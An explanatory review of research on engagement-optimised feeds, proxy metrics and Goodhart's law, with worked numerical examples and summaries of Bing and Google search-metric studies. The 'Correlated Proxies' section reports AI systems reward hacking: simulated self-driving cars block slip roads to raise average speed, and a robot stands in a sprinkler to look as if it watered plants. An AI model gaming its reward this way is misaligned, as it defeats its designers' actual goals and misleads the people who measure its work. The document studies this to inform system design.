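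The company should not always keep p as low as possible, because funny or exciting items may be both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable. In the last row, p rises to 0.5 and v rises with it to 2.4, which leaves her better off than at the start. If v keeps rising at the same rate, her benefit peaks at p = 0.5, but sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.9, where she views between 13 and 14 items and her benefit is zero.

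### When session length is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions isn't the best one for the user, it is more moreish than the best feed, or it holds her interest for longer with items that are worth less to her, or both.

Even someone with perfect self-control can spend more time on a platform and benefit less from it. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a person looking for a tutorial. One clear video solves her problem and she leaves, while a series of confusing ones takes longer to teach her the same thing. Suppose the clear video is worth 6 points to her, each of five confusing ones is worth 1.5, and the time each video takes would be worth 1 point if she spent it elsewhere (W = 1). She gains 5 points from the clear video or 2.5 from the five confusing ones, and a company that maximises viewing would give her the five.

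Maximising engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all items have roughly the same value. The main way to lengthen sessions is then to keep the deliberate part of the user interested, which is good for her. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on how much she can lose. Suppose moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.1, the value of each item, v, stays within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed would hold her for five items and give her about 5 points. If the platform chose the feed with the longest sessions instead, she would lose at most about 0.7 points. If p can be as high as 0.5, the limit rises to about 2.6 points, or about half. But a company that sees only session lengths can't check whether its content meets these conditions.

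Behaviour other than session length can help a platform tell whether users are better off. In an example with v = 2 and q = 0.8, three people have alternatives to the app worth 0.5, 1.2 and 1.8 points per item. When p is 0, all three open the app and view five items each, 15 in total. When p is 0.5, the person with the best alternative stays away and the other two view six each, 12 in total. When p is 5/6, only the person with the worst alternative still opens the app, and views ten. Average session length has doubled, but two of the three people no longer use the app. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how many people use a service and how often, as well as how long they stay.

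This gives some support to Instagram's practice of judging changes by the number of visits. But that practice works only if people deliberately decide to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a video embedded on another site can reach someone who never made that decision, and a notification might do the same.

A company can also suggest that users take a break. Someone who is still interested will usually ignore the suggestion, but someone who is only hooked gets a chance to leave. If many people leave straight afterwards, the feed was probably very moreish. Similarly, if turning on autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Both inferences rely on assumptions about how a break or autoplay affects people, which the designer can't get from the usage data.

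Offering people a choice of what to watch next doesn't remove the problem. If each of five thumbnails independently has a 20% chance of appealing to the user's impulsive part, the chance that at least one does is 67%. A longer list also gives the deliberate part better options, so some choice is useful. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a company testing for engagement tends to offer more options than is best for the user, though it sometimes offers too few.

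Some of these results depend on how well people know themselves. The user quits when S reaches zero because she correctly predicts how a typical visit will go. If she underestimated how long she would be stuck, she would keep opening an app that left her worse off, and the company would see no warning. The model also leaves out habit, which was central to Becker and Murphy's account of addiction. The basic ambiguity needs much weaker assumptions, since it arises whenever people sometimes stay after they would rather have left. Experiments on regretted use are needed to measure how often that happens.

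S is not a measure of need either, because it records only what the deliberate part of the user thinks the session was worth.

### Why recommending the best items can also fail

A company that distrusts engagement might decide to recommend whatever is most worthwhile. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes how one co-author tried choosing a film this way. Their first Netflix DVD was the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, which they returned unwatched after four months. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when they had little else to do.

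Anwar and colleagues study which item a user chooses, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues study how long she stays. Each item has some *enrichment*, meaning what the user really wants from it, and some *temptation*, its immediate pull. She picks the option with the highest weighted combination of the two, and one of her options is always off the platform. In this invented example, enrichment has a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6.

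| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Comedy | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Off the platform: scrolling another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Off the platform: studying for an exam | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |

If she would otherwise be scrolling and the platform recommends only the documentary, she goes to the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the comedy, she gets 6. Recommending both gives the same result, because she would still pick the comedy. But if she would otherwise be studying, the comedy leaves her 3 points worse off, and she would be better off if the platform recommended nothing. The right recommendation depends on what she would do if she closed the app, which her viewing history may not show.

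Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with all the relevant information should pick, at each step, the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user will choose something else. In simulations and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, their method did better than ranking by past choices or by enrichment alone. A real platform would have to estimate enrichment and temptation, and their way of estimating them assumes that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. They also limit their claims mostly to services such as Netflix and YouTube, because people on a social media feed have usually consumed a post before they can decide whether to.

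### Losses without a self-control problem

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose what is best for them from what they are shown, with no conflict between two selves. Optimising engagement still greatly reduces their welfare in the model.

On each visit, the platform shows two items and the user takes one or neither. *Popular* items are worth about the same to everyone. *Niche* items are worth a lot to a few people and have a slightly negative value for everyone else. For example, a popular item might be worth 1 point on average, while a niche item is worth 99 points to one person in a hundred and −1 to the others. Each item's appeal also varies slightly at random from visit to visit.

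The platform measures only whether a user takes an item. When it offers two popular items, users take one about 84% of the time. A user who loves niche items takes one almost every time she sees it, so identifying her and showing her niche items can raise her rate by at most 16 percentage points, even though the value she gets from each visit rises from about 2 points to about 99. Replacing a popular item with a niche one lowers everyone else's rate to about 76%. If users who love niche items are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items, so it never finds out who would have loved them.

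Besbes and colleagues propose a policy called PEAR. It first shows each user a mixed pair, one popular item and one niche item, and after every choice it updates the probability that the user is a niche-lover. It keeps offering niche items as long as that probability is no lower than it was at the start. When niche-lovers are very rare and very keen, a single refusal of the niche item practically rules out that the user is one. Other users choose the niche item by chance about 9% of the time, so they see a mixed pair only 1.1 times on average before the platform returns to popular items.

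The table compares PEAR with showing only popular items. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives to each visit relative to the one before.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in average benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The more the platform values later visits, the less it loses overall by experimenting early, because the loss occurs about once per user, while users with niche tastes benefit on every visit.

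The large gains in benefit come from a limiting case that Besbes and colleagues analyse, in which the share of niche-lovers shrinks towards zero and the value they get grows without bound. Nearly the whole gain goes to this tiny group, and everyone else loses slightly at the start. If one person in a hundred valued niche items at 10 points instead of 99, the average gain would be closer to 4%. The researchers also ran simulations in which the platform had no information on how much people valued either kind of item. It showed everyone a mix for a fixed number of visits and then only the kind each person had chosen more often. When few people liked niche items, there were again large gains in benefit and tiny losses in engagement.

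Their result is more encouraging than the tutorial example. The woman in the new city might click on a popular video every night, and the platform would learn little from it. If it once showed her a notice from a choir that rehearses near her flat, it could learn a lot from whether she chose the notice or the video. This assumes that she knows before she clicks what the choir would be worth to her, as users in the model always do.

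### What creators make for the ranking

In all these models, the platform chooses from content that already exists. But creators respond to the ranking, and *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models what they would choose to make. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as sensational headlines. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort and make the content worse for the user. The platform shows her the most engaging item she would accept, and she accepts anything at least as good for her as leaving.

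In a simple version with two creators, the user's benefit is 1 + quality − tricks, engagement is quality + tricks, and tricks take no effort. The 1 is what she gets from a post made without effort or tricks. If one creator's post leaves her with any benefit, the other can outrank it by making the same post with more tricks, so creators keep adding tricks until she gains nothing. If the platform chose at random, neither effort nor tricks would make a post more likely to be shown, so creators would use neither and she would get 1 point. If the platform could rank by quality alone, the posts she saw would have an average quality of two-thirds and she would get 1.67 points. Engagement ranking produces the same average quality, but the tricks reduce her benefit to zero.

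Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is always worse for users than random choice when users are all alike and get some value from an effortless post. If they get no value from effortless posts, both methods leave them with zero benefit. The proof doesn't carry over to a mixed audience. For two groups that differ in how well they tolerate tricks, the researchers found cases where engagement ranking beats random choice when the groups are fairly similar, and cases where it loses when they are further apart. The random baseline is also better for users than it sounds, because the platform first removes anything the user would refuse.

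Ranking by engagement can reduce total engagement. When users vary widely in their tolerance, each creator aims at a narrow group, has few viewers to win, and invests little in quality. Immorlica and colleagues show that ranking by quality can then produce more total engagement. This can't happen when users are identical.

The model also predicts that quality and tricks go together, since a creator who adds tricks must add quality to keep people from leaving. The researchers looked for this in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, using the tweeter's apparent anger to measure tricks and the number of likes to measure quality. Angrier tweets did get more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed, and almost absent for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. Likes are an odd measure of quality because they are a form of engagement, and the central claim is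 that engagement mixes quality with tricks. The data would also fit a simpler explanation, that anger attracts likes.

One result is that making tricks harder can lower quality, because creators then put effort into tricks that could have gone into the content. Immorlica and colleagues take this as a reason for platforms to publish their ranking rules, as X has done. But better content doesn't necessarily leave users better off. In the example above, tricks take no effort and quality is as high as it would be if the platform ranked by quality, yet the user still gains nothing.

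In the model, users can also see how much quality and how many tricks an item contains before they consume it, whereas real clickbait works largely because people can't. Users in the model never do worse than if they had left, but someone misled by a headline easily could, so the model may understate the harm from deception.

### The work of training a feed

Users also change their behaviour in response to the ranking. If someone knows that a platform learns from her clicks, she may skip a video she would enjoy to avoid seeing twenty more like it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people do this by having 750 participants use a music player the researchers had built. They told half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how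 the system learns people's tastes and then listened again.

Participants who read that the system mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour, which Cen and colleagues take as evidence that participants weren't mainly doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, though some may have been. Nearly half of the participants said they also adapt their behaviour on real platforms. Some ignore things they like, browse in a private window, or keep separate accounts for different moods.

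Engagement is harder to interpret because the same person with the same tastes will click differently depending on how she thinks the system works. If a listener skips a favourite song to protect her recommendations, the platform will probably conclude that she dislikes it. When a platform changes its ranking, its old data may also no longer describe how people behave.

Strategic behaviour might still help users get what they want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead a user has to think for this to work. In his model, the user's deliberate part decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her impulsive part decides how long she stays with it. The algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves, estimates her type from what she accepts and refuses, and shows her whatever it predicts will produce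 the most engagement.

One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose a calm song leads her to play four songs and one of the singer's leads her to play eight. While she is working, accepting a calm song is worth 10 points to her and accepting one of the singer's is worth 8. If she accepts everything, the algorithm gets the most plays by recommending the singer. To change that, she has to accept the singer's songs less than half the time, and she gives up 8 points each time she refuses one, in return for better recommendations later.

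If enough listeners share her taste, occasional refusals may be enough. The harder case is when listeners who prefer the singer dominate the algorithm's expectations. She will then refuse the singer only if the number of recommendations she looks ahead is greater than

(value of the better item) / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

which here is 10/(10 − 8), or 5. If she looks less far ahead, she accepts the singer every time and the algorithm never learns what she wanted. If the singer were worth 9 points to her, she would have to look ahead 10 recommendations, and if the singer were worth 2, just over one. So users find it easiest to train away content they get little from, and hardest to train away content that is nearly as good as what they want. They lose less each time in the hard cases, but over hundreds of recommendations the loss adds up.

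A button that signals disinterest makes this easier. If pressing it takes the user 1 point of effort, the horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5, because she can press it and still accept the singer almost half the time. The horizon falls further if pressing the button takes less effort.

Shirali assumes that users know how much each item is worth to them and that the algorithm interprets their refusals correctly, but the listeners in Cen and colleagues' study often had to guess how a real platform would interpret their behaviour. The user's deliberate side must also be in control when they refuse an item, which may be realistic for someone choosing music at a desk but is less so for someone tired at eleven at night. Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that mostly offers validation may keep people talking longer while delaying their progress. A patient who wanted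 to change this would have to turn down comforting conversations until the system stopped offering them.

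## What happens when only some of what a person cares about is rewarded?

Kleinberg and colleagues represent everything a user could do away from an app by a single number, the value of her time. But she divides that time among friends, sleep, work and other things she cares about separately, and a feed may take more from one of them than from the rest. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a system that optimises some of the things a person values and ignores the others. They find that it can make her better off for a while and then much worse off, although its objective never changes.

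### Diversion and friendship

In this invented example, the woman in the new city has ten free hours a week. She spends *a* hours on diversion and *b* hours with friends, and her benefit is

U = ln a + ln b

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra hour of either is worth less to her than the one before. A second hour with friends adds 0.69 to U, for example, and a tenth would add only 0.11. Her hours can't total more than ten (a + b ≤ 10), and b never falls below 0.05, which is about three minutes a week of talk with a neighbour. She starts with one hour of each, which makes U zero, and gets nothing from the other eight. A company then tunes its app to increase a, the only quantity it measures.

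| Stage | Diversion (a) | Friendship (b) | Benefit (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The app fills half her spare time | 5 | 1 | 1.61 |
| The app fills all her spare time | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| The app takes half an hour from friends | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| Almost no time left for friends | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Friendship at its minimum | 9.95 | 0.05 | −0.70 |
| Best possible week, for comparison | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |

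At first the app uses only time she was wasting, so the company's metric and her benefit rise together. Once that time is used up, every further minute is one she would have spent with her friends. The last increase, from 9 hours to 9.95, raises the metric by about 11% but leaves her worse off than before she installed the app. A company that checked on its users early would have found real gains and had good reason to continue.

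In the example, the app is assumed to use up her spare time first. It could equally have taken her hour with friends first, because the metric would have been the same either way.

### The two theorems

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general model, a person values L *attributes*, and her utility rises with each of them. Increasing any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources, and each attribute has a lower bound. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The system changes the world gradually, stays within the available resources, and pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value.

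Theorem 1 states that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state. The reason is that if a missing attribute were still above its lower bound, the system could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy does include. The proxy would then rise, so it had not yet reached its maximum.

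This doesn't yet show that the person is worse off, since the ignored attributes may matter little. Theorem 2 concerns the size of the loss. For any level of utility u, however low, optimising any partial proxy will eventually take the person to u or below, as long as an ignored attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds if and only if, for every u, the set of possible states worth at least u to her is *compact*. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.

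The argument resembles the first proof. Compactness guarantees that one of the possible states worth at least u has the highest proxy score. The system can beat that score by further reducing an attribute the proxy omits and using the freed resources to increase one it includes. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so it is worth less than u.

Diminishing returns are a common reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility it adds per unit of resources spent on it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, the condition holds under some further technical assumptions. In the example, the sensitivity of diversion is 1/a and that of friendship is 1/b. At nine hours of diversion and one of friendship, an hour moved from friends to the app therefore costs her far more than it gives her. If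 her time with friends could fall to one second a week, she would end at about −5.9 instead of −0.70. (The theorem strictly requires a utility function that covers negative amounts too, which logarithms don't, but the example behaves in the same way as b approaches zero.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to content recommendation, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because measuring diversity is costly and measuring wellbeing is extremely hard. Utility rises, levels off and then drops below its starting point, and the same happens whichever two attributes they reward. If no attribute can fall below zero, the highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each attribute. Rewarding the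 sum of two attributes leads to about 7.1 of each, none of the other two, and a utility of 14.1. This utility is the designer's and includes advertising revenue, so it doesn't measure users' welfare.

### How much there is to lose

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that Theorem 2 shows only that optimisation would be harmful if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. Suppose the woman never gives up her weekly half-hour call with her sister, so b can't fall below 0.5. The app then stops at 9.5 hours of diversion, where U is 1.56. That is less than half of U in her best week, but higher than when she started.

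Neth also finds the compactness condition too demanding, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Harm from a partial proxy doesn't require unlimited losses. He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if, in the best possible state, at least one ignored attribute is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then misses the best state.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some ignored attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves the person worse off than she is today.

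Both conditions hold in the original example. With the weekly call to her sister, only Minimal Balance holds.

The outcome also depends on where a person starts. Someone who spends five hours on each activity begins at 3.22 and loses almost four points. Someone with one hour of diversion and three minutes of company begins at −3.0 and rises to −0.70, because she has no more company to lose. The same app could therefore harm sociable people and help isolated ones, who would still be isolated. Measuring how much time real products take from friends requires trials.

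Neth points out that these results concern the long run. They don't show how soon the harm begins, which depends on how the system reaches its final state. He also notes that Theorem 1 doesn't require the rewarded quantity to be good for anyone. It would apply even if engagement rose because a need had gone unmet.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once officials use them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the more familiar version of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers.

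The *regressional* variant affects every imperfect measure. Suppose a company scores videos by engagement, and each score is the video's benefit to viewers plus random noise. If benefit and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a video that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better for viewers. The company will overestimate its top-ranked videos if it takes their scores at face value, but those videos will still tend to be better for viewers than the rest.

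In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range in which anyone observed its relationship with the goal. A company may have found that longer viewing goes with more enjoyment among people who watch for between ten minutes and an hour, but that is little evidence about someone who watches for six hours. The company's model may have been too simple, or viewing may become a different kind of activity at that length. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds they were built for.

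The *causal* variant arises when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades can raise the measure of learning without teaching students anything. Similarly, people who enjoy an app may open it often, but if the company sends more notifications, they may open it more often without enjoying it more.

The *adversarial* variant involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, creators do something similar when they add tricks to their posts because a feed ranks by engagement.

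These mechanisms call for different remedies. A more accurate measure helps with random noise, for instance, but may do little about creators who adapt to whatever the company measures. A measure can also diverge from a goal because the system takes resources from whatever the measure leaves out (Theorem 1).

### Paying for what is easy to count

Economists had already studied this problem in the design of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to drill the basic skills in the tests. The paper also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating.

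In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides her attention among several tasks and finds effort equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. A bonus for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. They show that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure some of the work well. The harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the case for rewarding the one that is easy to measure.

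A fixed wage makes sense for teachers because most of them would still teach without a bonus. A ranking system has no professional standards to guide it, so a company that stops rewarding engagement must choose another way to order posts, perhaps by date.

Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other results may be more useful to a designer. One is that employers should separate tasks where they can, giving the easily measured ones to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another. A company could likewise keep a ranked video feed apart from messages between friends, so that the system optimising viewing has no control over the messages. The other is that restrictions can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure. A nightly time limit the woman sets for herself protects her sleep and friendships without requiring the company to measure either.

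### Correlations that break under optimisation

Companies usually choose a proxy because it has correlated with the goal in the behaviour they have seen so far. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. A measure counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the goal in the situations that arise under the *base policy*, which is how a system behaves before anyone optimises it for the proxy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system optimised for the proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy did.

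Aral and colleagues found that people who spent more time on a platform tended to ask for more money to leave it. This finding reflects how people used platforms at the time, and the link might be weaker for a feed designed to keep people on it much longer.

Laidlaw and colleagues show how this can happen in a simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But self-driving cars trained only to raise average speed blocked the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely and raised the average, while the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so data on their behaviour could not have revealed the flaw in the proxy.

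The researchers found the same pattern in every environment they tested. The table gives scores on the true goal for four of them. Higher scores are better.

| Simulation | What the system optimised | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy, with a penalty for straying from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | A score that left out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
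| Blood glucose control (thousands) | A score that put the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | A smaller model's estimate of human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

In a fifth test, a robot had to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered. The chatbot result is not evidence about whether anyone was better off, because the "true goal" was only the score of a larger model of human preferences.

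The last column shows that a flawed proxy can still be useful if the system doesn't stray far from behaviour in which the proxy was reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the benefit:

gain in the goal ≥ (gain in the proxy − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

Here r is the correlation between proxy and goal under the base policy, D measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old, and both gains are in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8. If the proxy improves by 0.4 and D is 0.5, the goal must improve by at least 0.125. If the proxy improves by 1 but D is 2, the lower limit is −0.25, so the goal may get worse even though the proxy improved more.

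The theorem measures how far a system departs from the base policy by the situations it brings about, because small differences in individual actions can add up. In the glucose simulation, a controller gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, but the patient's typical glucose level ended up far outside the healthy range. A feed might similarly change each evening only slightly and still have a large effect over a year.

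The researchers got the best results in the table by trying different penalty strengths and reporting the one that did best on the true goal. A company would need some way of measuring that goal to do the same, or to estimate r for the formula.

### Counting everything in the wrong proportions

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company may not solve this problem by measuring more of what users value, because a proxy can include every attribute and still trade one against another at the wrong rate.

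Suppose the company in the example rewards friendship as well as diversion, using the score 2a + b. Moving an hour from friends to the app always adds one point, however little time she has left for friends, so the system again ends at 9.95 hours of diversion and 0.05 of friendship. That week scores 19.95, while her best week scores 15. The ranking formulas at X and LinkedIn are also weighted sums, although they add up predicted actions instead of benefits.

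The general result applies when the possible amounts of each attribute are limited. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy increasing in every attribute will take a person to a given level of value or lower if and only if the frontier contains a state worth that level or less to her. If diversion in the example can't fall below 0.05 either, the worst points on the frontier are worth −0.70, so no proxy of this kind is guaranteed to take her any lower. If every state on the frontier were good for her, the wrong weights would do less damage.

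Their other results concern a system that has passed a test of how often it agrees with human judgement. In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, a system can pass and still be catastrophic if the test allows it to be wrong about even one state. *Catastrophic* means that unlimited optimisation leads to the worst possible state. For example, a railway controller that can set two switches in four ways could agree with people about three of them but give its highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. If people regard some states as perfect, the test can allow more errors and still rule out catastrophic systems. If the states form a continuum, no test that tolerates a small rate of error can rule out every catastrophic system, because a system might be wrong only about the worst state and those very close to it, and score the worst state highest.

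Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that such proxies exist, and that the ones they construct for continuous worlds are not very natural. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. The results also assume unlimited power to optimise, but a feed can't put its users in every possible state. For a company that ranks posts, the problem of weights is probably more relevant.

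### When a partial measure does no harm

Theorem 1 assumes that the attributes compete for resources, which is a strong assumption because things people value often come together. Suppose an hour with a friend is 1.5 times as diverting for the woman as an hour alone with the app. A company that rewarded only diversion would do best by having her spend all ten hours with friends. Max-Neef would have called such an hour a synergic satisfier. If an hour with a friend were only 0.8 times as diverting, the company would do best by keeping her alone with the app. Optimising a partial proxy can therefore serve the whole person when the best way to raise the proxy also provides the other things they value.

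Even when attributes compete, a system that uses spare resources first does no harm until those resources run out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that one remedy is to hold the ignored attributes fixed, because any rise in a suitably chosen proxy then raises utility. In the example, the app would stop at nine hours of diversion and would not take her hour with friends. They accept that it would be hard to keep a real system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

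Their other remedy is to update the proxy regularly so that it rewards whatever currently matters most. When she has nine hours of diversion and one of friendship, the sensitivity of diversion is 1/9 and that of friendship is 1, so the company should start rewarding friendship. U rises as her hours move from the app to her friends, until she spends five on each and the sensitivities are equal. If the company kept rewarding friendship after that, it would cause the same harm in reverse, leaving her hardly any time to herself.

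Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee improvement in this way only if the system never wastes resources, meaning that it reduces an ignored attribute only to increase a rewarded one, and changes things slowly enough for people to update the proxy in time. If the system might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. They also prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In this combination, the proxy covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity at each step, and the system leaves the others unchanged.

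Neth objects that this requires a company to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters at the moment. A company that could do that would hardly need a proxy. A cruder option is to optimise less hard. Cross and colleagues suggest systems called *quantilizers*, which choose from, say, the best-scoring tenth of their options instead of always taking the top one. Neth suggests optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things start to get worse, and then looking for a better one. This only requires knowing whether someone's life is getting better or worse, but he concedes that even this can be hard to tell. Harm may take time to appear and may have other causes. If the woman's colleague stops inviting her to dinner in March, she and the company may both fail to connect it with the evenings she spent on the app in January.

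## Can engagement rise because a need was not met?

A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain that people had to search again to find what they wanted, and that they clicked on more advertisements because these looked more relevant beside the bad results. The bug seemed to advance both of the executives' main long-term goals for Bing, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues point out that these short-term figures were a poor guide, because following them would have meant making the results worse on purpose.

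### Why Bing counts sessions

To find a better criterion, the team broke the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The number of users can't be used to judge a search experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. The number of queries per session, where a session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity, is ambiguous. More queries may mean that people are struggling, and fewer may mean that they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues would like to minimise the number of queries a person needs to complete a task, but software can't easily tell where one task ends and the next begins.

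That left sessions per user, which the team made a key part of its criterion because satisfied users should come back more often. Suppose someone uses Bing for four tasks a month, each in its own session, and needs two queries per task, or eight in total. If the results get worse and she needs 2.25 queries per task, her total rises to nine while her sessions stay at four. If she then takes one of the four tasks to a rival, her Bing queries fall to 6.75 and her sessions to three.

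*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how Bing later tested its metrics against a collection of past experiments. A panel labelled each experiment as good or bad for users, drawing on user studies and feedback as well as the usual metrics. Queries per user, queries per session and the rate of clicks on advertisements all matched the labels better when a fall, rather than a rise, was counted as good for users. So these metrics regularly rose at Bing when a change was bad for users, and the bug was an extreme case.

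Sessions per user had the lowest score of the common metrics, mainly because it hardly ever changed. The score counts only experiments in which a metric changed by a statistically significant amount in the right direction. Dmitriev and Wu argue that if a person's need for search is constant, extra sessions have to come from another search engine, and few people change their habits that much during a short experiment. It is reasonable to assume a constant need for search, but not necessarily for a social app.

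### Leaving because the search worked

A search can also succeed with little measurable engagement. Someone who types "weather New York" reads the forecast at the top of the page and puts her phone away. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) uses the term *good abandonment* for searches like this, where the results page meets the searcher's need without a click or another search.

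Researchers sampled Google queries that were not followed by a click or another query within 24 hours. In the United States, an ideal results page could have answered up to 54.8% of these abandoned queries on phones and 31.8% on computers. The figures were lowest in Japan, at 32.3% and 19.0%. These are upper limits, because the researchers had to guess from each query what the person wanted. They judged that the pages Google had actually shown clearly or possibly answered about 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries.

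Asking people why they left is a more direct check. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) reports that people often abandoned a search because they were satisfied, but that one case in five was unrelated to satisfaction. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues gave 60 people small tasks, such as finding a sports score, and found no significant correlation between time spent on the results page and satisfaction. People who swiped further down the page were slightly less satisfied. By combining many such signals, the researchers could separate good from bad abandonment with 75% accuracy.

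Microsoft has since adopted this kind of measurement. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, asked trained judges to watch recordings of whole search sessions and decide which queries had succeeded.

| Queries | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| The user clicked a result | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| The user clicked nothing | 53.2% | 46.8% |

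The sample contains a higher share of difficult sessions than normal traffic, so the percentages don't apply to Bing as a whole. The judges also inferred success from what they saw, without asking the searchers. Even so, treating every search without a click as a failure would have been wrong for more than half of those searches in this sample.

Summaries written by AI make the problem more common. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's generated summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. An article in The Decoder on a Pew Research Center analysis with the same click rates adds that 26% of people ended their session after a page with a summary, compared with 16% after a page without one. The summaries may have answered their questions, but people can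 also leave satisfied with a wrong answer. The comparison also can't establish what caused the difference, because Google shows summaries for some kinds of question more than others.

Clicks are also harder to interpret when a search engine shows an AI summary. Search engines normally treat a long visit to a linked page as a good sign. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that after an AI summary, the same visit may mean that the summary left something out or that it made the reader curious about a related subject.

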